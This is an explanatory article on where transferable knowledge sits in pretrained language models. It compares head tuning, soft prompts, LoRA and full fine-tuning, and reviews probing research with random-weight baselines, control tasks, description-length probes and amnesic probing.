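# Where transferable knowledge resides in pretrained language models: frozen representations and tuned components

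## Pretrained models, frozen parts and tuned parts

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Making one useful normally takes two stages. During pretraining, the developer runs a very large collection of text through the network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts missing or upcoming words well. During adaptation, someone applies the pretrained network to a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Adaptation tends to need much less data than training a new network on the same task, so something must carry over from pretraining. Researchers have tried to find out what carries over and where in the network it is stored, mainly by freezing some weights (leaving them unchanged), training others, and measuring how well the network performs.

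Pretraining needs no labels, because the text supplies its own answers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability of each token given the ones before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole sequence:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. BERT, the Google model behind much of the earlier research in this area, learned instead by filling in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the smaller of which was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage. None of that text needs sentiment labels. The informal reason to expect pretraining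 to help with sentiment anyway is that a model that has to continue "I walked out after an hour. What a" will do better if its internal state reflects the writer's opinion, since "waste" is then more likely than "triumph".

### From tokens to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the arithmetic in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model has a table with one row of $d$ numbers for each token in its vocabulary, where $d$ is the model's width. A token's row is its embedding, written $h_i^0$ for the token in position $i$. The embeddings then pass through a stack of $L$ layers, and each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position.

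An attention layer makes the first addition, which brings in information from other positions. It multiplies the vector at position $i$ by a query matrix to get a query, and the vectors at positions up to and including $i$ by a key matrix to get keys. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts the results into weights that sum to one. The layer also multiplies the vectors at positions up to and including $i$ by a value matrix, averages the results using the weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the main vector. In "not a good film", this lets the vector for "film" reflect the word "not".

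The other addition comes from a feed-forward layer, also known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. One matrix expands the vector to a greater width, a simple non-linear function $g$ acts on each entry, and another matrix shrinks the result back to width $d$. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ computes

$$m_i = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_i^{\ell-1}), \qquad h_i^{\ell} = m_i + g(m_i W_{\mathrm{in}}^{\ell})\,W_{\mathrm{out}}^{\ell}$$

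The vector $h_i^{\ell}$ is the model's representation, or hidden state, for token $i$ at layer $\ell$. The attention and feed-forward layers make up the transformer body. The output head follows the last layer and is a single matrix $W_U$ that turns the final hidden state into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

Only this last matrix is specific to predicting the next token. The hidden state it takes as input is a list of $d$ numbers, and an engineer can attach a different map to it.

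### Four ways to adapt a model

In the lightest method, the engineer replaces the output head with a new one that has one score per label, trains the new head on labelled examples, and freezes the embeddings and the transformer body. Wei, Xie and Ma (2022), in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*, call this head tuning. When the head is linear, the method is also called linear probing. Researchers train probes with the same setup, but to measure what the frozen representations contain rather than to do the task.

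A soft prompt puts the trained parameters at the input of the network. An ordinary written prompt enters the model as a series of embeddings from the frozen table. Prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, places $p$ free vectors of width $d$ before the embedded input and trains only those vectors, which need not correspond to real tokens. Gradients pass back through all the frozen layers to reach them, but the weights of those layers stay fixed. The original output head stays in place, so the model outputs its answer as a word, such as "positive". Prefix tuning, a closely related method, adds trained vectors at every layer rather than only at the input, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

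LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, alters the computation inside the layers. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, add the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ is small, which restricts the change to a few directions. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one.

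Full fine-tuning freezes nothing. Training starts from the pretrained weights and continues on the new task, and every weight may move.

### The same task at four sizes

The sentiment task shows how much these methods differ in size for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Ettinger and colleagues give these dimensions for the smaller Olmo 3, which largely copies its predecessor, OLMo 2. OLMo 2 has 7.30 billion parameters, according to a table in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). About 6.5 billion of them are in the transformer body. Most of the rest are in the embedding table and the output head, each of which has a row or column for each of the 100,352 vocabulary tokens.

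A two-class head has 4,096 weights and one constant for each class, or 8,194 numbers in total. A soft prompt of 20 vectors has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. LoRA at rank 8 gives each 4,096 by 4,096 matrix a $B$ and an $A$ with 32,768 numbers each. The query and value matrices of all 32 layers make 64 such matrices, so using LoRA on all of them requires training 4,194,304 numbers.

| Method | Frozen | Trained | Numbers trained | Size relative to the model |
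|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | Embeddings, transformer body | New two-class output head | 8,194 | 0.0001% |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | The whole model | Vectors before the input | 81,920 | 0.001% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | All original weights | Low-rank additions to query and value matrices | about 4.2 million | 0.06% |
| Full fine-tuning | Nothing | All weights | about 7 billion | 100% |

Some models, including the larger Olmo 3 model, have a narrower value matrix to save memory, so the LoRA figure for them would be somewhat lower.

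These parameter counts are poor predictors of what each method can do. The head acts only once, after the last layer, and can only divide the space of hidden states into favourable and unfavourable sides with a flat boundary. A single prompt vector has half as many numbers as the head, but the attention layers can use it at every depth, so it can change the whole computation. A LoRA update changes how the layers process every input.

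### Three meanings of "the knowledge is in the model"

Suppose all four methods succeed on the film reviews. The claim that the model already contained knowledge about sentiment could mean at least three things, and the methods' success would not support them all equally.

It may mean that the knowledge is readable, in that a simple classifier can recover the reviewer's opinion from the frozen hidden states. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (Tamkin, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes probing as a measure of how transferable representations are, meaning how well a simple classifier does a new task using only features from a model trained on something else.

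Or it may mean that the model's own layers can use the knowledge to produce the right answer after a small change, such as a soft prompt or a low-rank update. Researchers call this training elicitation when it brings out an ability the model already had, and teaching when it supplies one the model lacked.

Finally, the pretrained weights may just be a good starting point for training. Tamkin and colleagues define the transferability of parameters as how much it helps to start from these weights when training updates the entire network. They use a separate term because full fine-tuning transfers the weights, which define a series of functions for processing text, rather than a fixed set of features. These functions can change considerably during training, so they may help with a task even if they initially extract nothing related to it.

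A model can satisfy one of these meanings and fail another. For example, a hidden state in a middle layer might encode the reviewer's opinion in a form that a classifier can easily read, while the later layers ignore it. Probes detect what a network encodes, which it may not use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false positives in the study of neural networks, lists confusion between the two among the field's persistent errors.

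Conversely, a linear head can fail even when the hidden state contains everything the task needs. Suppose one direction in the hidden state records whether the wording is positive and another records whether the writer is being sarcastic. The writer's real opinion is favourable if the words are positive and sincere, or negative and sarcastic. No linear boundary separates those two cases from the other two, so a linear head fails. Further layers could combine the two signals, and a prompt might induce them to do so. Wei and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified model of text, in which a soft prompt and a linear head together can recover labels under weaker conditions than a linear head needs alone. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is absent. It shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researcher looked, as *Excess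 Separability* (2026) notes in reviewing the probing literature.

Weights can also be valuable without being readable in either way. An early layer might join word pieces together and link each negation to the word it modifies. A sentiment classifier would gain little from that layer's output, but the layers above could learn their task much more easily. Something like this probably explains why Tamkin and colleagues found that probes of BERT's first six layers performed near chance, yet those layers still improved fine-tuning. With enough labelled examples, however, training may rebuild what a layer once held, in which case even a perfectly readable layer makes little difference as a starting point.

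### What a small trained part can prove

Most arguments about frozen models rest on the inference that if a tiny trained part is enough to solve the task, the frozen part must supply the knowledge the task requires. Parameter counts give this inference some support. A crude word list, with a single score for how favourable each of the 100,352 tokens is, would need twelve times as many numbers as the two-class head contains. The head is too small to store even that list, so the structure it uses must come from the frozen layers beneath it.

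However, the information a head uses from the layers underneath need not come from pretraining. A network with random weights also gives different tokens different vectors, and its layers preserve some of the differences. Averaging the hidden states of a review therefore leaves a rough record of which words occurred in it, and a head can learn from the labelled examples which parts of that record are associated with praise. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, describe earlier work in which training one linear map on top of frozen random layers was enough to approximate very general classes of functions.

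The worry applies to sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment on 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews, which trained linear probes on every layer of pretrained BERT and of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The pretrained model beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but a significance test could not distinguish it from the random copies at any layer, although its advantage over them was growing in the later layers. The experiment is too small to show that BERT's pretraining contributed nothing to sentiment, but it does show that a score well above chance was not, by itself, evidence of a contribution.

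In other cases the pretrained weights clearly matter, and comparison with a randomly initialized model shows roughly how much. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for interpretable features among the individual dimensions of hidden states, using a score where 0.5 is chance. The trained Qwen 3.5-4B scores 0.801, and the same architecture with random weights scores 0.608. For Mistral 7B, the scores are 0.844 and 0.679. About a third of Qwen's margin over chance, and half of Mistral's, is therefore present without training.

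The same objection applies to soft prompts. Hsu and Lai proved that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can, given the right soft prompt, approximate any function whose output changes only gradually as its input changes. In their construction, each prompt vector stores one sample point and the function's value there. Attention then averages the stored values, giving the most weight to the samples nearest the input. The prompt therefore contains all the knowledge about the task, and the frozen layer provides only the lookup mechanism.

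This method needs many prompt vectors, which is some reassurance about short prompts. If the inputs vary in ten independent directions, halving the error bound given by the paper's formula takes roughly 64 times as many vectors, even for the smoothest functions the paper considers. Twenty vectors would therefore achieve little with this method. But the proof concerns prompts constructed by solving equations for a one-layer network, and it sets no limit on what training might find in a deep one. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that random transformers also solve four algorithmic tasks when only their embeddings and output head are trained.

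A small trained part is therefore good evidence for pretraining only if the same part, trained on the same examples, fails or does clearly worse on a copy of the network with random weights. Randomising all the weights tests the contribution of pretraining as a whole, while randomising only the transformer body and keeping the pretrained embeddings tests whether the pretrained layers add anything to what the embeddings already hold. Full fine-tuning leaves no part frozen, so a comparison with a random start measures how much the pretrained weights help the network learn the task, whether or not it could do any of the task beforehand.

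## Reading a frozen model with probes

A probe is the most direct test of whether knowledge is readable in a frozen model. The usual example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe, a classifier, labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Linguists have tagged large collections of text by hand. The right tag often depends on context. For example, "book" is a noun in "read the book" and a verb in "book a table".

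The researcher first runs the tagged sentences through the frozen model and stores the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ of every word at one layer $\ell$. From then on the model plays no part, and the stored vectors are simply the inputs to a small classifier:

$$p(y\mid h_i^{\ell})=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_i^{\ell}+b)$$

The probe is the linear head used in head tuning, with one row of $W$ and one entry of $b$ for each tag. The researcher trains a new probe for each layer on the tagged words and measures its accuracy on held-out sentences. For questions about pairs of words, such as whether one is the subject of the other, the probe can take as input both words' hidden states and their entry-by-entry product.

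### What linear probes recovered

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) applied this method to every layer of six early pretrained models, using seventeen tasks. The models included two sizes of BERT and three versions of ELMo. The original version of ELMo used recurrent layers, which process text one word at a time. For comparison, they trained linear probes on GloVe, a table that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, and collected the best published results from specialised systems without pretrained contextual models.

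| Task (scores out of 100) | Probe on GloVe | Best probe on a pretrained model | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 90.5 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| Role of a preposition (place, time, goal and so on) | 40.8 | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| Finding grammatical errors | 14.9 | 46.5 | 39.8 |
| Recognising names of people, places and organisations | 53.2 | 84.4 | 91.4 |

Linear probes matched or beat systems built for a single task, except on names. They also did poorly on fine points of syntax, such as finding the exact words that an "and" joins.

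To find out whether the low scores came from missing information or from the limits of a linear probe, Liu and colleagues tried two stronger probes on ELMo, with nearly equal numbers of parameters. One added a hidden layer, so it could combine features of a single word's state non-linearly. The other put a small recurrent network before the linear classifier, so it could also use information from other words. On grammatical errors, the linear probe scored 29.4, the probe with a hidden layer 47.5, and the recurrent probe 48.9. Most of the information the linear probe missed was therefore in the word's own state, in a form it could not use. When the task was to name the phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree, the scores were 67.5, 78.8 and 85.0, so a good part of the information needed was spread over the states of other words.

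### Why the middle layers do best

In the recurrent versions of ELMo, the first recurrent layer gave the best features for most tasks. In the transformers, the best layer varied with the task and was usually near the middle. Liu and colleagues also trained new output heads to predict neighbouring words from each ELMo layer, and found that the layers that gave the best predictions did worse on the probing tasks. Their explanation is that a vector of fixed size can hold only limited information, so a layer that specialises in the pretraining task becomes less useful in general.

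The pattern has held up in newer models. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models, including Llama 3, Pythia, BERT and Mamba (which is not a transformer), on 32 tasks of classifying, clustering or ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews similar results from other kinds of comparison, including work in which a multilingual model's representations of different languages grew more similar until about three-quarters of the way through the layers, then less similar.

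To explain the advantage, Skean and colleagues measured how compressed each layer's states are. They stack the states as the rows of a matrix $Z$, take the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of $ZZ^{\top}$, and compute an entropy:

$$S(Z)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

The entropy is low when a few directions account for most of the variation. In Pythia, which predicts each token from the ones before it, entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, and the dip deepens during training. Skean and colleagues suggest that these layers discard noise and keep what matters for meaning. Image models give this some support. One trained to predict the next patch of a picture had the same dip and did best in its middle layers, while four trained in other ways kept improving up to the last layer. But compression is probably not the whole explanation, because BERT's middle layers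 also beat its last one even though its entropy stays high throughout.

An engineer who attaches a new head to the last layer may be using one of the layers from which information is harder to extract.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe's score may come from its own labelled examples rather than from pretraining, so researchers compare it with the same probe on an untrained network. Liu and colleagues' probes averaged 79.1 across their target tasks on ELMo's first recurrent layer. They averaged 39.3 on the same layer of an ELMo with random weights, well below the 60.6 they averaged on GloVe.

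In a less drastic version of this check, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the recurrent layers above them. The gap was much smaller, with a linear probe tagging the part of speech of 96.3% of words correctly, against 97.2% with the trained layers. Good word vectors, randomly mixed with those of neighbouring words, are evidently almost enough for part-of-speech tagging. The trained layers mattered more for finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, where the probe's accuracy was 89.7% with trained layers and 79.9% with randomised ones.

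Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task, which measures how much a probe can memorise. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For example, "the" might always be tagged as a verb and "dog" as a comma. No model could have learned these tags in pretraining, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

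On the real tags, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3%. On the random tags, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Because the larger probe could memorise most of an arbitrary assignment of tags to words, its accuracy on the real tags was weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, the most common way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably help.

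However, control scores depend on the representation as well as the probe. Random tags are easiest to learn when the word is easy to identify from its hidden state. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower tagging accuracy than its first but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), and suggested that probes on the first layer relied more on word identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) extends this objection to control tasks in general, after its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags despite appearing to be the most selective probe in the paper's other tests.

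Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their success.

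### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that also reflects the effort needed to achieve it. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label to which it gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident, correct predictions require few bits. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed for him to obtain one.

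Their online code handles this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels with no help from a probe, at $\log_2 C$ bits each for $C$ possible labels. Both then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all $n$ labels have arrived. If $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after $t_i$ labels, and the last block ends at $t_S=n$, the total is

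$$L=t_1\log_2 C-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

A representation has a short code if the probe can learn the rule from few examples. In the experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data, or about 950 words.

ELMo's word vectors before any layer has added context encode real tags better than Hewitt and Liang's random ones when judged by code length, which was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Accuracy alone would suggest the opposite, since a large probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. Memorisation is enough for the random tags because they never depend on context, whereas real tags are sometimes ambiguous without it.

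Voita and Titov also compared trained layers with random ones placed over the same trained word vectors. On a larger tagging dataset, the accuracies were close, at 97.8% for the trained layers and 95.7% for the random ones, but the code lengths differed more, at 192 and 294 kilobits. The word vectors alone needed 462 kilobits, so the random layers achieved more than half of the trained layers' saving just by mixing in neighbouring words.

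### Why a probe cannot measure new information

Description length also helps with a deeper objection. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing a representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains once $R$ is known. A basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that no computation on a sentence $S$ can increase its information about $T$. The model's states $f(S)$ are such a computation, so $I(T;S)\ge I(T;f(S))$. Now suppose that no two sentences produce the same states. This is a mild assumption, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. Someone could then in principle recover the sentence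 from its states, and applying the theorem to this reverse step gives

$$I(T;f(S))\ge I\big(T;f^{-1}(f(S))\big)=I(T;S)$$

BERT's states must contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence, and so must the states of a random network that keeps sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about the model. They also see no difference between extracting a task and learning it, so they recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. They object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a real part of knowing a language.

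Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show that the argument does not always hold for real probes. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. A strong probe on multilingual BERT reduced it to 0.23, and one on fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, reduced it to 0.39. But in Basque, the probe on BERT left more uncertainty than the one on fastText, 0.36 bits against 0.29. In theory, BERT's states should leave no more uncertainty than fastText, because they determine which word is present and therefore its fastText vector. The probe could not learn that relation from 73,000 training words. Probes trained on finite data measure how easy the information is to extract, and Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to define ease of extraction more rigorously. Voita and Titov's code length is one way to do so.

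By the same estimates, BERT added little information beyond word identity. It beat fastText at part-of-speech tagging in only five of eleven languages. It did better than fastText at labelling grammatical relations in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was 12% of the initial uncertainty.

Two criteria for choosing a probe, selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' measure of information gain, are closer than the dispute over them suggested. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) showed in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that the two have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms, and lead to very similar choices in practice.

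Ease of extraction is still worth measuring, because it is what pretraining can change. A raw sentence contains its own grammar, but a linear classifier cannot extract it. Later layers also start by multiplying the hidden state by matrices, so information a probe can easily extract is probably easy for them to use.

### Readable information that the model does not use

Testing whether later layers use a property that a probe detects requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's hidden states and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

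They began by training a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech. If the classifier relies on a single direction $w$, the following step deletes that direction from every hidden state:

$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Now $w\cdot h'=0$, so the classifier gives every altered state the same score. But another classifier may still predict the property from a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new classifier on the altered states, deleted its directions too, and continued until a linear classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered states to BERT's original output head.

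Deleting directions does some harm whatever they encode, so a control run deleted the same number of random directions. The results for BERT's last layer, in percent, were:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (most common label) | Word prediction before | After removal | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
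| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

BERT's output head clearly depends on part of speech. Removing this information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by fewer than five. Accuracy recovered fully when Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct tags as extra input and trained a new output layer. A probe finds phrase boundaries easily, but deleting them did not lower accuracy. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy sharply, but this is weak evidence that the head depends on them, because the procedure deleted up to 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and random deletion did almost as much damage.

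In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's pretraining, removing part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, and removing phrase starts lowered it from 57.7% to 56.9%. Phrase boundaries therefore have a very small effect. Removing them from the middle layers had a larger effect, so the network may use them there and simply leave a trace of them in the top layers. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and it may also remove correlated properties.

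Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much damage removing a property caused. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but enough to show that a high probe score cannot replace an intervention. Probe scores are similarly poor at predicting which layers help fine-tuning.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

Facts raise the same issue in a more practical form, since a model might encode the right answer to a question and still output a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$, and let $M$ be any method of scoring answers. Then

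$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[M(q,a)>M(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

is the share of pairs that the method puts in the right order. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. The internal method is a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer.

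One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Two of the candidate answers are correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four are wrong, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's probability of generating each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, its probability of replying "True" did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

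The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each generated 1,000 answers to every question. The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of fact. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the answers perfectly even though the model had not produced a correct one in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

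The objection that the probe learned the task is weaker here because Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of its training data, and a linear classifier fitted to other questions cannot store who makes the B58. However, the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions of the same four kinds, while the external methods received no training.

That difference can matter a lot. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) followed models' verdicts from the hidden state to the output and found that the information was lost at the last step. The models' scores separated the cases well, but an offset pushed the final answers to the wrong side of the threshold. Correcting this offset, without fitting it to the type of example under test, raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 50.0% to 81.0%. Much of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore need only a better threshold.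 An offset cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, though, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change how the answers rank.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one linear probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. For Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for the correct option was more accurate than the model's own answers on every benchmark. The probe for the model's choice was even more accurate, often above 90%. So when a model is about to answer wrongly, probes can read both the correct answer and the wrong one from its hidden states.

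It is less certain that these signals are the model's own knowledge. A probe for correctness might instead respond to patterns in the questions and answers, such as some topics being harder than others. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites work in which predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as probes of the model in question. It therefore compares each probe of a model's own states with the best external predictor, and counts only the difference as privileged knowledge. According to *LUMOS* (2026), probing studies consistently find a gap between internal and expressed knowledge, but they rarely check what the model saw in training. Without that check, a probe that ranks "Volvo Buses" first might be detecting a fact from the training text or a good guess based on the name.

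## Training only the output head

Engineers also train output heads simply to perform a task. Head tuning takes little compute because the hidden states never change, so the model computes them only once for each training example. One copy of the frozen model can serve many tasks, each with its own small head. Head tuning is compared with full fine-tuning on the same labelled examples, whereas a probe's score needs controls to be interpreted. The performance gap between head tuning and full fine-tuning measures how much the task gains from changing the layers underneath.

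### When frozen features keep up

Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of ELMo and the smaller BERT on seven datasets. The scores on five of them, out of 100, were:

| Task | BERT frozen | BERT fine-tuned | ELMo frozen | ELMo fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in news text | 92.2 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.0 | 93.5 | 91.8 | 91.2 |
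| Whether one sentence follows from another | 84.6 | 84.6 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 78.1 | 84.8 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| How similar two sentences are | 82.9 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 75.5 |

BERT did about equally well frozen or fine-tuned on the first three tasks, but fine-tuning helped it a great deal with paraphrase and similarity. ELMo did better frozen on every sentence-pair dataset, by up to 3.3 points.

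Peters and colleagues attribute this pattern to how closely pretraining resembles the new task. BERT's pretraining included judging whether one sentence followed another in a document, which is similar to comparing two sentences, while ELMo was pretrained only to predict words. Architecture probably matters too, since ELMo's recurrent layers have difficulty relating two sentences. Removing an added attention step that compared the two sentences directly lowered ELMo's fine-tuned similarity score on the development data from 80.2 to 38.5.

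However, Peters and colleagues gave the frozen models a lot of help by feeding a learned mixture of all their layers into a sizeable task network, such as a recurrent network for finding names. When they removed that network from frozen ELMo, leaving only a thin layer that chose the sequence of labels, the score for finding names on the development data fell from 95.5 to 91.9. Fine-tuned ELMo reached 95.5 with the thin layer alone. If the model's own layers cannot change, new layers may have to turn its general features into features for the task.

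A recent experiment shows how much depends on the classifier rather than on the frozen features. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, froze RoBERTa-large, an encoder similar to BERT, and fitted increasingly elaborate classifiers to its hidden states. One improvement was to put each text into a template with a blank, such as the review followed by "It was ___", and read the hidden state at the blank. Another was to read twelve layers and sixteen templates at once. Their full method also fits non-linear classifiers, uses RoBERTa's own predictions for the blank, and selects from 113 candidate classifiers. It solves for the weights of each classifier exactly, without gradient descent. With 512 training examples per dataset, the average accuracies in percent were:

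| Method | 11 datasets used to develop the method | 6 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on the last layer | 87.2 | 63.0 |
| Linear head on the last layer, one template | 90.1 | 68.8 |
| Linear head on twelve layers, sixteen templates | 92.5 | 67.4 |
| Full method, RoBERTa still frozen | 93.8 | 70.7 |
| LoRA | 93.4 | 69.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.2 | 70.2 |

On the first eleven datasets, a better classifier closed the six-point gap between a plain linear head and full fine-tuning. On the six other datasets, which are a fairer test, the full method was ahead of ordinary fine-tuning with 512 examples and slightly behind it with 8,192. The strongest competing method was full fine-tuning through a template, where the model answers in words. It beat the full method by 0.5 points with 512 examples and by 1.3 with 8,192. Uddin and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap exists because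 fine-tuning changes the representation, though they did not test this.

Training only the head sometimes works better than also training the model beneath it. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) describes a model that scores documents for use as pretraining data. Its performance plateaued at a much higher level when only the head was trained than when the underlying embedding model was trained too. The paper tentatively attributes the difference to overfitting or unstable training.

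### How fine-tuning can damage good features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) identified another reason full fine-tuning can do worse than training only the head. A new task usually needs a new head, which starts with random weights or zeros. Full fine-tuning starts changing the layers below immediately, while the head is still wrong, and fits them only to the training examples.

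Their mathematical model has two linear layers. A matrix $B$, which comes from pretraining, turns the input $x$ into features $Bx$, and a head $v$ turns the features into the output $v^\top Bx$. If training minimises the squared error $L$ over examples $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, the gradient for $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L=2\sum_i\left(v^\top Bx_i-y_i\right)v\,x_i^\top$$

Every term of the gradient $\nabla_B L$ ends in a training input $x_i^\top$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then $x_i^\top u=0$ for every $i$, so $(\nabla_B L)\,u=0$ and fine-tuning never changes the features $Bu$. It does change the features along directions that occur in the training data. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

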